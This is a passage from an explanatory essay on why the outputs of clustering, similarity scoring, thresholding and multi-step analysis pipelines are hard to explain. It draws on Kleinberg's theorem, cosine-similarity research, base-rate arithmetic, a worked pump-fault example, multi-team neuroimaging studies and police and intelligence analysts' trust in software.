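None of the nine results is four. That doesn't refute the four subtypes, because Sorooshyari and colleagues tried only three algorithms. The answer also changed when they used three genes instead of all 22,283. But an analyst who reported any one of these numbers without naming the algorithm would leave out most of the reason for it.

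It would be convenient if mathematicians could settle which algorithm is correct. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, gave a reason to doubt this. He proposed three properties that a clustering method ought to have if it works from the distances between records:

- Scale invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged. Switching from metres to feet should not matter.
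- Richness means that every possible grouping is the answer for some set of distances.
- Consistency means that the groups stay the same if records within a group move closer together and records in different groups move further apart.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can have richness, scale invariance and consistency together. By richness, one set of distances makes the method put every record in a single group, and a second set makes it put each record in its own group. If the smallest distance in the first set is 2 and the largest in the second is 10, dividing every distance in the second set by 5 leaves none larger than 2. By scale invariance, each record must still be in its own group. But each distance is now equal to or smaller than the corresponding distance in the first set, where all the records were in one group. By consistency, moving records within a group closer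 together can't change the groups, so all the records must also be in one group, which is a contradiction. The same argument works whatever the two distances are.

Consistency is the property people most often dispute. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*. Moving records within a group closer together can produce two tight subgroups. A sensible person would then see two groups, but consistency forbids splitting the original group.

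Mathematicians have avoided the theorem's conclusion in several ways. Kleinberg considered fixing the number of groups in advance, so that richness has to cover only groupings with that many groups. The argument above then fails, because "all together" and "all separate" can't both be possible answers. Another way is to let groups split when their members move closer, and to drop the requirement that the method be able to leave every record on its own. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) lists this repair, but objects that k-means still doesn't qualify as a clustering method under it. Others have applied the axioms to measures of a grouping's quality instead of to the method that produces it.

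Kuroda and colleagues changed the output to a hierarchy, in which a large group can contain smaller ones, so the two knots can appear without breaking up the group around them. They proved that infinitely many methods of this kind satisfy versions of all three properties at once. These methods can give different results, and none of them finds everything that the others find. However, any finite collection of them gives the same result for groups that are sufficiently well separated.

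Because of the theorem, an analyst can't defend a flat list of groups by saying that the method has every desirable property. Someone gave up one of those properties, usually by choosing an algorithm, and the analyst should know which one. The theorem doesn't prove that clustering is meaningless, though people sometimes read it that way.

An analyst explaining a single record may learn more from the counts that Sorooshyari and colleagues kept for each tumour. With their settings, each tumour is left out of the clustering in about 40 of the 200 rounds and then assigned to a group. If it goes to the same group in 38 of those rounds, the label is fairly secure against changes in the sample, but at 21 it is close to a coin toss. When they set k-means to find four groups in the VDX data, tumours in even the most stable group were assigned to it only 49% of the time on average. In simulated data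 with four real but overlapping groups, the average was about 97%. High counts still don't prove that a group exists, for the reason Pinto and colleagues found, but low counts are a good reason not to rely on a label.

### Similarity scores and the choice of features

Two burglaries can be alike in method but not in place. Whether the first is more like the second or more like a third burglary in its street depends on whether method or place matters more. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar means nothing until someone specifies the respects in which they are similar. Someone also has to decide how much each respect counts, and that can change quickly with the context. Much earlier, in a passage from Plato that Evolving Thoughts quotes beside Goodman, Protagoras remarked that even black and white resemble each other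 in some way.

Goodman went too far in concluding that similarity was useless to philosophy and science. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) draws on psychological models of how people judge likeness and argues that his criticisms are valuable but don't justify giving up the concept. One of these models, by the psychologist Amos Tversky, scores the similarity of two things from the features they share and the features that only one of them has, with a weight on each part. Such a formula answers Goodman because anyone can read the features and weights and dispute them.

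Matching software has features and weights too, but it often returns only the score. A common one is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|x| × |y|)

Here x and y are the two records as lists of numbers, and |x| is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows from the origin to x and y. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

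For the records (1, 1) and (1, 0), the cosine is 1 / √2, or about 0.71. If the second dimension is a shoe print measurement, recording it in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies it by ten. The records become (1, 10) and (1, 0), and the cosine falls to 1 / √101, or about 0.10, although only the unit has changed. The ranking can change as well. The records (1, 0) and (0, 1) were equally good matches for (1, 1) before the switch, but afterwards the second scores above 0.99.

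Most modern matching uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model learns for each item during training. Unlike shoe print measurements, their dimensions have no units to look up. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the scale of each dimension can be arbitrary.

Some linear models that recommend films learn one list of numbers for each user and one for each film. They predict a user's interest in a film by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product). If a user's list is (2, 3) and a film's is (4, 5), the prediction is 8 + 15 = 23. If the user's second number is multiplied by ten and the film's is divided by ten, the lists become (2, 30) and (4, 0.5), and the prediction is still 8 + 15 = 23. Rescaling the second number this way for every user and film leaves every prediction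 unchanged, but it changes the angles between the films' lists, and therefore their cosine similarities.

One common training objective favours no scale over another. Steck and colleagues worked out a special case exactly and showed that one permissible scale gives every pair of different films a similarity of zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that reasonable choices of scale gave vastly different similarities. An analyst who asks why two items scored 0.9 might find no explanation except an arbitrary choice of scale.

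A second common objective penalises large numbers in the two sets of lists separately, which fixes the scale. This makes the similarities unique, but Steck and colleagues say it is an open question whether they are the best ones. Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep neural networks to have similar or larger problems, but did not show this.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but disputes the warning that people drew from it. If training forces every item's list to have length 1, stretching one dimension and shrinking another would generally break that rule, so the arbitrary choice of scale disappears. The proof is a little loose, because a collection of items with a special pattern could be rescaled and still obey the rule, but a large and varied collection is very unlikely to have such a pattern. Bouhsine stresses that the constraint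 has to apply during training, because setting the lengths to 1 afterwards does not undo the arbitrary scale's effect on the angles.

ArcFace, a well-known method for training face recognition models, applies such a constraint. An analyst who uses a system trained this way has less reason to fear that its scores are arbitrary in the way Steck and colleagues described. The analyst can ask the vendor whether the model was trained for the score it reports.

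Other work from 2026 also suggests that the reliability of cosine similarity depends on the model. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) explains that many changes of coordinates preserve all the information in an embedding but alter its cosine scores. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given text model, based on the geometry of its embeddings. Such checks are useful because the errors can be systematic. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that for BERT, an early language model, cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgements.

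Even a well-trained score doesn't meet Goodman's objection, because it may rank faces very accurately without showing whether two of them matched on the eyes, the jaw or the lighting. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, came closer to an answer for text. When two embeddings are scaled to length 1, their cosine similarity is the sum of the products x₁y₁, x₂y₂ and so on, so each dimension makes its own contribution to the score. The original dimensions rarely mean anything to a person, so Yamagiwa and colleagues rotated them using independent component analysis, and many of the new dimensions correspond to recognisable topics. A score of 0.80 might then consist of 0.50 from one topic, 0.20 from another and 0.10 from everything else. An analyst could use this breakdown to say in what respect two records are alike,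 provided that the names people give to the dimensions are accurate.

### Cut-offs and rare events

Thresholding returns "yes" if a score meets the cut-off and "no" otherwise. It discards the distance between the score and the cut-off, so the analyst can't tell from the answer whether a "no" was a near miss. A system can avoid this by passing the score along with the answer.

The cut-off also sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Lowering it catches more true cases but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. No cut-off eliminates both errors unless the scores perfectly separate the true cases from the rest. Somebody has to judge how many missed cases are worth accepting to avoid one false alarm, and the analyst often inherits that judgement as a number in a settings file.

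Suppose a collection of 100,000 records contains 100 true cases, and the system flags 99% of the true cases and 1% of the others. It sounds excellent. It flags 99 of the 100 true cases, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,900 records, or 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 flags are right, which is 9%. In general, the share of flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the base rate (the share of records that are true cases), d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so f dominates the result. Suppose that stricter cut-offs gave the rates in the lower rows of this table:

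| Cut-off | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True cases flagged | Other records flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | about 10 | 88% |

The high cut-off makes a flag far more trustworthy, but it misses 30 true cases instead of one. A counter-terrorism team might prefer the first row, while a team that sends out fines might prefer the last.

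*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two break-ins that each affect ten records. Even if a detector caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson expected security officers to learn to ignore such a system. He based this on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because no experiments on security staff existed at the time.

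His traffic figures are assumptions from 25 years ago, and modern networks produce far more records. That probably makes the problem worse, as he predicted, because harmless activity grows faster than attacks.

There are several ways to handle a low base rate. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies instead. Erbacher, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should examine false alarms as closely as real detections. This would help analysts, who could then check for the usual causes of false alarms.

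An analyst who has to defend one flag needs the score, the cut-off, both error rates at that cut-off, and the base rate. A vendor can supply the first three from its own software and tests, but the base rate depends on where the customer uses the system, and often nobody knows it. In a police face search, for instance, it depends on how often the person in the picture has a booking photograph in the database. If the person has none, a system that always returns the top 20 candidates will return 20 wrong ones.

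## Why a chain of operations is harder to explain than its parts

An analyst could learn everything that fitting, clustering, matching and thresholding leave out and still be unable to explain the output of a pipeline built from them. The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, the parts that bear on whether the result deserves belief.

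Like observability, opacity depends on the person. One reader of a mathematical proof may consider a step important to the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Opacity is "essential" when human limits make it impossible for the person to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys thinks most scientific simulations are opaque in this stronger sense.

Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* quotes an earlier book by Humphreys, in which a process is transparent if someone can break it into steps that are "methodologically acceptable both individually and in combination with the others". Pipelines made of textbook methods generally meet the first condition but have trouble meeting the second.

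Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers Humphreys's definition of opacity too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His definition is more useful here because under it a chain can be more opaque than its parts without being impossible to understand.

### A pipeline small enough to check by hand

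Suppose a program watches a water company's pumps for signs of a fault. One pump warms up, and its temperature is 0, 3 and 4 degrees above normal at hours 0, 1 and 2. The program then does four things:

1. It fits a straight line to the readings by least squares. For three evenly spaced readings, the slope is half the difference between the last and the first, so here it is (4 − 0) / 2 = 2.0 degrees per hour.
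2. It clusters an archive of five earlier faults by their slopes, which were 1.0, 1.4, 2.4, 5.0 and 5.4. With two groups, k-means puts the first three together, with a centre of 1.6, and the last two together, with a centre of 5.2.
3. It scores the new event's similarity to the nearest centre as 1 / (1 + distance). The distance from 2.0 to 1.6 is 0.4, so the score is 1 / 1.4, or 0.71.
4. It flags the event as a likely fault if the score is at least 0.70.

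The event gets a flag. An engineer who has to justify sending a crew might try changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Event's slope | Nearest centre | Score | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.71 | Yes |
| The archive gains a fault with a slope of 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.59 | No |
| The last reading is 4.2 instead of 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.67 | No |
| The middle reading is 30 instead of 3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.71 | Yes |
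| K-means looks for three groups | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.71 | Yes |

The new archive record concerns a different pump and a different fault, but it moves the centre of the lower group away from the event. If someone adds it on Tuesday, an engineer who reruns Monday's analysis will not get Monday's flag. An ordinary record can also prevent the flag. A second fault with a slope of 1.4 would move the centre to 1.55 and lower the score to 0.69, which is too low.

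Oddly, a pump can lose its flag because its last reading is higher. With this archive, the four steps together flag a pump if its last reading is between about 2.3 and 4.1 degrees above its first, or between about 9.5 and 11.3. Pumps in the gap between these ranges get no flag, although they are heating faster than some flagged pumps. An engineer who knew this rule could explain any flag in a sentence, but the rule doesn't appear in any of the four steps, and it changes whenever the archive does.

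Anyone who saw a middle reading of 30 degrees would be alarmed, but it wouldn't change the flag, because the slope of a line fitted to three evenly spaced points doesn't depend on the middle one. The line would fit very badly and leave large residuals, but the first step passes on only the slope.

With three groups, the score and the flag stay the same but the explanation changes. The centres are 1.2, 2.4 and 5.2, so the event matches a group that contains a single earlier fault. With two groups, the engineer would have said that the pump resembled three slow-heating faults. Someone who sees only "0.71, flagged" can't tell which explanation is right. The number of groups also determines whether the archive affects the flag. With three groups, the extra record of 0.4 leaves the 2.4 fault in a group of its own, and the flag stays.

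### Three ways in which steps depend on each other

The pump's flag depends on records that have nothing to do with the pump, which is normal for any step that learns from data. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle covers settings and the selection of data as well as inputs. It isn't literally true, since changing the middle reading changed nothing, but an engineer can't tell which changes matter without following them through the whole chain.

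The people responsible for one step may also not know who relies on it. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", systems that use another system's output as input without its maintainers' knowledge. In the pump example, the maintenance department might add old faults to the archive for its own purposes, unaware that each one shifts a centre.

Errors in different steps can cancel out. Suppose the thermometer read slightly low, so the last reading should have been 4.2, and a clerk entered an archive slope of 2.7 as 2.4. With both errors, the distance is 0.4 and the pump gets a flag. With neither error, the slope is 2.1 and the centre is 1.7, so the distance and the flag are the same. But if someone repairs the thermometer and leaves the archive alone, the distance becomes 0.5 and the pump loses a flag that it would get from correct data.

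Sculley and colleagues warn of the same problem on a larger scale. A model that learned from a badly calibrated input has probably adapted to the fault, so someone who corrects the input without telling anyone can disrupt the model. Teams sometimes make this worse by training a second model to correct the first one's output, then a third to correct the second's. They can eventually reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate harms the whole system. These warnings come from experience, and the paper doesn't measure how common the problems are.

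Errors can also shrink for most of the chain and then grow suddenly. Raising the pump's last reading by 0.2 degrees raises the slope by 0.1 and lowers the score by about 0.05, but this small change moves the score across the cut-off and changes the answer. The original score was so close to the 0.70 cut-off that an extra 0.06 of a degree would have been enough to change the answer, and many thermometers can't reliably measure a difference that small.

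Finally, people choose each step's settings to suit the other steps. The cut-off of 0.70 makes sense only for slopes in degrees per hour. If a programmer switches the first step and the archive to degrees per minute, all the distances become 60 times smaller. Even an event halfway between the two centres would then score 0.97 and be flagged. Both units are valid, so a test of the fitting step alone would find nothing wrong. Sculley and colleagues recommend that a program label a number with what it is and how to use it, because a bare 0.70 passed from one step to another is ambiguous.

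Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, finds this mutual dependence in climate models. Scientists can't simulate every process in detail, so they represent some, such as how air takes up moisture, with adjustable parameters. They judge a value for one parameter by how the whole model behaves, taking the other values as given. Since every model has errors, this tuning tends to make them compensate for each other in ways that are hard to see afterwards. A value chosen this way can't be right or wrong by itself. Lenhard also mentions the Red Bull Formula 1 team, which struggled with its engine software in 2014 and couldn't trace the poor performance to any particular setting.

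### Which step is to blame?

An analyst who doubts a result wants to know which step went wrong. The natural test is to undo one change at a time and see whether the result changes, but this can fail even in the pump example. Suppose the archive gains the 0.4 record and the last reading changes to 4.2. The score is then 0.56, and there is no flag. Removing the archive record raises the score to 0.67, and restoring the last reading instead raises it to 0.59, so neither brings the flag back. By this test, neither change is responsible for the missing flag, though each alone would have been enough to remove it.

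The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that climate scientists face a severe version of this problem. O’Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their case before disputing it. A climate model combines sub-models of the atmosphere, the oceans, the clouds and so on, and scientists would like to know how much each one contributes to the model's successes and failures. Lenhard and Winsberg gave three reasons why they can't:

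- The modularity is "fuzzy". The sub-models interact throughout the simulation, so its behaviour is not a combination of separate results.
- Programmers add kludges, inelegant pieces of code that make the model work better at the time but that nobody fully understands.
- Later parts of the model come to depend on earlier ones, kludges included, which makes the earlier ones difficult to change.

The first reason applies less to a pipeline than to a climate model, because when each step finishes before the next begins, someone can save and inspect its output. The other two reasons apply to any software that people have patched for years.

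O'Loughlin replies that scientists do find the sources of errors, and that Lenhard and Winsberg admitted that some had been found. His best example comes from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, where a model produced surface temperatures that were too high when scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times with different configurations and concluded that the cloud components were the main cause. A sceptic could still ask whether the clouds caused all of the error or half of it, but O'Loughlin points out that this objection would apply to any diagnosis. His example convincingly refutes the claim that diagnosis is impossible. However, this diagnosis took hundreds of runs by people who had built the model, and most analysts have neither the access nor the time.

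The best measurements of the problem come from a system that writes captions for photographs. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies the system's three components, which work in sequence. A detector lists words for what it finds in the picture and scores each one. A language model without access to the picture turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares these with the picture and picks one.

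One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had included the word but given it a low score, the language model had put it in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence anyway. Nushi and colleagues concluded that nobody could separate the three components' contributions by examining the error. So they paid online workers to correct a component's output for 1,000 pictures, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and had workers judge the final captions.

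| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers wrongly expected that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. But even a perfect reranker would have had limits. For 19.2% of the pictures, most workers couldn't find a good caption among the reranker's top ten, so the problem had started earlier in the chain.

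Some repairs made captions worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the word, the language model scored a bear in glasses as too unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's verbs lowered the overall share of satisfactory captions to 57.1%, a drop of seven pictures in 1,000. This is weak evidence of general harm, but it suggests that correcting the verbs didn't help because the language model couldn't use them.

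On average, the blame for errors was easier to divide between components than these cases suggest. The three separate repairs gained a total of 27.5 percentage points, and repairing everything gained 29.1. These averages help a designer decide which component to improve. They don't help much with a single caption, where a repair might do nothing or make the caption worse, and an analyst usually has to explain a single result. Some algorithms divide the credit for one output between steps, but they need a rule for dividing it.

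The method also requires intermediate results that people can read and correct, such as words and sentences, which rules out the hundreds of numbers in a face template. The complete set of repairs cost $1,850, which a company improving a product can afford but an analyst with one case to explain cannot.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

If the choices in a pipeline depend on each other, competent people who make different reasonable choices should sometimes reach different conclusions from the same data. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) tested this on functional MRI scans taken while 108 people made decisions about risk. Seventy teams, all but one of which had published such research before, received the data and nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular part of the brain. They had up to 100 days to analyse the data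 in their usual way and answer yes or no to each hypothesis.

No two teams used the same pipeline. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams answered yes, and for each of three others, only 5.7% did. Teams were more divided on the remaining five, with between 21.4% and 37.1% answering yes. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

The teams also submitted an intermediate result, a map of how strongly each point in the brain responded, before any cut-off. Most of these maps resembled each other, yet teams with very similar maps still gave different answers. The answers varied about as much even when the organisers applied one cut-off method and one set of boundaries for the brain region to all the maps, in place of each team's own choices. Small differences between the maps were apparently enough to change the answers.

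A property that matters can also arise without anyone choosing it. Teams with smoother maps, in which neighbouring points have similar values, were more likely to answer yes. Smoothing is a standard step with its own setting, but that setting had no significant relation to the answers. The organisers concluded that the relevant smoothness came from other steps, such as how teams corrected for head movements. A team that accurately reported its smoothing setting would therefore have left out the source of that smoothness.

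Experts didn't foresee the results either. Before publication, the organisers set up markets in which researchers bet on how many teams would answer yes to each hypothesis. The researchers, including those who had analysed the data themselves, guessed too high.

The disagreement looks less serious in some respects. When the organisers combined the teams' maps statistically, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses, so the teams' evidence was more consistent than their answers. Some of the differences were mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that were roughly the reverse of most others, and four of these teams had failed to separate the brain's response to a possible gain from its response to the task itself. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, likewise attribute some of the variation in studies of this kind to three avoidable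 pitfalls.

Since nobody knew the correct answers, the study measured disagreement rather than error. Simulated data can avoid this problem. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging*, which covers a different type of brain scan, reports that the choice of analysis affected the findings even on a simulated dataset, where analysts had fewer choices than in a real study.

A later experiment was more encouraging. Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025), in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, gave 38 teams two datasets from a technique that measures brain activity with near-infrared light. Again, no two pipelines were alike, but at least 80% of the teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about a group of people. Agreement was lower for hypotheses about individuals, and it depended on the quality of the recording. For example,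 an average of 52% of teams found a predicted response to left-hand finger tapping in people with clear signals, compared with 31% in people with noisy ones. This is discouraging for analysts in other fields, who mostly deal with individual cases and often with poor data, such as a blurred photograph.

Yücel and colleagues also tried to find out which steps caused the differences. The most likely candidates were the handling of poor-quality data, the model of the brain's response, and the statistical analysis. But they ran 47 separate regressions, and none of the effects remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Teams chose all the settings themselves in only about 27% of analyses. The rest relied on the software's defaults for at least one step, so those teams would have had to defend values that somebody else chose.

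Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, call the root causes of such variation an open question. To help answer it, they ran 24 typical pipelines on scans of 1,080 people and published the results. Because the people and the set of pipelines are fixed, researchers can study the effect of changing one choice at a time, which they can't do when 70 teams differ in many choices at once.

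### Does chaining make a result inexplicable?

The step from "harder to explain" to "impossible to explain" needs an argument, which might go like this:

1. To explain a result, an analyst must know every element of the process that bears on whether to believe it.
2. In a chain, the value of one step's output depends on the other steps, their settings and the records they used.
3. Testing each step by itself therefore doesn't establish that the chain is acceptable.
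4. The analyst can't examine the steps in combination, because there are too many combinations and the intermediate results are out of sight.
5. So the analyst can't explain the result.

The first premise is too strong if it covers everything that could ever matter to the pipeline. To explain the pump's flag, an engineer needs only the first and last readings, the centre of 1.6 and the cut-off. The two fast-heating faults in the archive could have had different slopes without affecting this flag. One result usually depends on far fewer elements than the whole pipeline does, though finding them takes work.

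The captions and the brain scans support the second premise well, and the third follows from it. The fourth is the most doubtful. If a pipeline has ten steps with three reasonable options each, testing every option separately takes 30 tests, while testing every combination takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049. But if each step affects only the next one, testing the options for neighbouring steps in pairs is enough, which takes 81 tests. Engineers design modular systems partly to make this possible.

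The economist Herbert Simon argued for modules with a parable, which Lenhard retells. Two watchmakers build watches with 1,000 parts each. Tempus adds one part at a time, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he has to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and combines these into larger units, so when interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. Modules help an engineer because she can understand and test what each unit does before adding it to the watch.

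*Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* takes this view of scientific software, blaming the supposedly inescapable opacity of simulations on modellers who fail to adopt sound software engineering. Verification and validation is also an established procedure for testing in stages. Verification checks whether the program calculates correctly, and validation checks whether the results fit the world. Jebeile and Ardourel (2019) note in *Verification and Validation of Simulations Against Holism* that this procedure is supposed to prevent a situation in which people can test only the whole model.

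Lenhard argues that a simulation isn't much like a watch, and he distinguishes two problems. In the milder one, modules that passed their own tests interact unexpectedly when connected. In the more serious one, people have adjusted each module to suit the others, so there is no separate test for it to pass. The pump program has both problems. Its clustering step works correctly but reacts to unrelated faults, and its cut-off has no correct value outside the chain.

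Better engineering can fix much of this, but dividing the code into modules isn't enough. Even if a programmer separates the clustering step from the archive, the centre will still move when the archive grows. Sculley and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of such data until someone has checked an updated version. If the water company froze its archive, the centres would stay at 1.6 and 5.2, and the engineer could write down a rule about the first and last readings that would hold until the next update.

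Tests of single stages would still miss cases like the teddy bear, where correcting the word list improved the list but made the caption worse. To find such cases, someone has to run the complete pipeline on cases with known answers, and the brain-scan study recommends using simulated data for this. But a good average on these tests doesn't explain a particular flag. To explain a flag, the engineer needs the slope, the centre and the members of the matched group from the actual run, which are available only if the program saved them.

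Freezing the archive may also cause the program to miss a new kind of failure, because a copy made in January contains none of the faults that happened since. The company could update the copy every month and record which version the program used for each flag, but Sculley and colleagues warn that several versions of the same data are expensive to maintain.

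## What analysts report when they cannot see the computation

It is easy to list what an explanation needs for an invented four-step program like the one that checks the pumps. Analysts who use real software often can't name what they are missing, and tend to say that they don't trust the tool or that it scares them. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and design projects with a few dozen people at most, but it is detailed enough to separate complaints about hidden computation from complaints about bad data, poor training or lack of time.

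### The clustering that scared a crime analyst

One of the fullest accounts comes from VALCRI, an EU-funded project to build software for criminal intelligence analysts. Police analysts regularly look through recent crimes for new trends. They traditionally use a spreadsheet with a row for each crime and a column for each feature they consider useful, such as the time of day or the way in. Much of this information is in free-text descriptions of how the offender acted, so somebody has to read every report. Jentner, Sacha and colleagues (2018), in *Making Machine Intelligence Less Scary for Criminal Analysts*, describe two years of work on the Concept Explorer, a tool that automates much of the job. By the end, it worked like this:

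1. The software extracts terms such as "rear", "window" and "climb" from each report, using lists of concepts that the designers discussed with police experts.
2. It looks for sequences of terms that recur in the same order, and keeps any that occur in at least 5% of the reports. The sequence "window, steal, door" probably describes a burglar who came in through a window and left through a door, while "window" alone could refer to either.
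3. It represents each crime as a list of ones and zeros that record which sequences the report contains. It then calculates how similar the crimes are, and the analyst can make some sequences count more than others.
4. A projection turns the similarities into a flat map, on which each crime is a dot and similar crimes tend to be close together.
5. A clustering algorithm divides the dots into coloured groups, and a table shows how often each sequence occurs in each group.

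As with the pump, these steps depend on each other. The clustering algorithm works on the flat map, so a different projection can produce different groups from the same crimes. The features of a burglary also depend on which other burglaries the analyst has selected. Among 2,000 reports, a sequence must occur in 100 to count. In one example, the analyst narrowed the selection to 46 reports of burglars who climbed on to a roof. A sequence then had to occur in only two, so the software described the same crimes in finer detail.

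An early version showed many of the choices at once, in a grid of small maps beside the main one. The grid had a column for each of three projection methods and a row for each set of features. The designers expected it to reveal interesting patterns, but it only confused the analysts, who didn't understand the projections and had little trust in the system.

The designers then cut the display down to one map and animated the dots, so that users could watch them move when a setting changed. At first the software regrouped the crimes after every change, so the dots moved and changed colour at the same time, and analysts lost track. After automatic regrouping was switched off, analysts could change the projection, keep the old colours, and see whether a group stayed together or scattered. Jentner and colleagues call this a "quantum leap" for their users. It probably helped because people could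 see the effect of one step at a time.

Analysts still had to choose a clustering algorithm and set its parameters. K-means needed the number of groups, and DBSCAN needed a distance and a minimum number of points. One user told the designers, "Your clustering scares me to death!" Jentner and colleagues link the remark to these parameters in one passage and, in another, to sessions in which analysts had to use the tool alone. Both explanations are plausible, since people who managed reasonably well with a developer's guidance were much more hesitant without it.

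In response, the designers replaced the technical names with descriptions of what to expect:

| Step | Technical name | New label | What the method does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | PCA | Linear | Keeps the directions in which the crimes vary most |
| Projection | MDS | Distances | Keeps the distances between crimes as accurate as it can |
| Projection | t-SNE | Neighbors | Keeps each crime near its closest matches |
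| Clustering | K-means | Non-overlap | Produces clearly separated groups |
| Clustering | Hierarchical | Overlap | Allows groups to overlap |
| Clustering | DBSCAN | Outliers | Leaves some crimes outside every group |

The designers also replaced the parameters with a slider that gave more groups as the analyst moved it right. They placed projection controls above the map and clustering controls below it. A second map showed which sequences tended to occur in the same crimes. They also rearranged the table to give each group its own row. Analysts kept returning to the tables, which resembled their spreadsheets, even though comparing crimes there took much more effort.

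Some of these changes made the chain easier to follow, but the slider also hid part of it. An analyst who used DBSCAN could say that she had asked for more groups, but not what distance the algorithm had used to form them. A record of the run could supply that distance, and the Concept Explorer kept a record of the weights, projections and clusterings that a user had tried. The developers had added this record to study how people used the tool. The analysts didn't find it particularly useful, but the project's legal and ethics board considered it crucial for court cases where analysts must justify their decisions. On the continuum that Endert and colleagues described, such a record is of little use for a loose story but essential for a formal argument.

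Jentner and colleagues conclude from expert feedback that their changes made the tool less scary. One expert was a software developer and data analyst inside the project who builds tools for police forces. The others were German criminal investigators with no training on the system, who found it very complex at first glance but relevant to analysts' work. The project had not yet compared the old and new versions in a controlled test or checked whether the tool helped anyone link crimes correctly.

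The analysts had also become more familiar with the tool over the two years, and its features had improved. When police analysts compared an early prototype's results with the actual reports, they thought the results were fairly random, so some of their distrust was justified. The case is good evidence that the early versions overwhelmed people, but it can't show which change helped most.

### How intelligence staff gain and lose trust

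In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked people in US intelligence work to describe an incident that made them gain or lose trust in an AI system, then analysed what happened. This method, called the critical incident technique, avoids relying on general opinions of a tool, since people who give them may be repeating what they have heard. The 29 participants described 30 incidents. Explainability and performance were the most prominent factors, and most incidents involved at least two factors.

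Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI* reports early results from the same project, covering nine incidents in naval intelligence in which someone gained or lost trust in a system. Explainability, which in this paper includes feedback and being able to understand the system, was a factor in eight incidents, including all five in which someone lost trust. The system's usefulness was a factor in six, three in which someone gained trust and three in which someone lost it. The sample is very small, and people probably remember dramatic events best. The counts also show only that a factor was present, not that it caused the change in trust.

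One of the project's incidents took place on an aircraft carrier off the coast of Virginia. A junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that, given the ship's location and other intelligence, the threat couldn't be there. The software labelled anything it detected as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out. The sailor didn't know about this setting, and the display didn't show the reason for the label. The sailor's whole section needed nearly half the deployment to win back the officer's trust.

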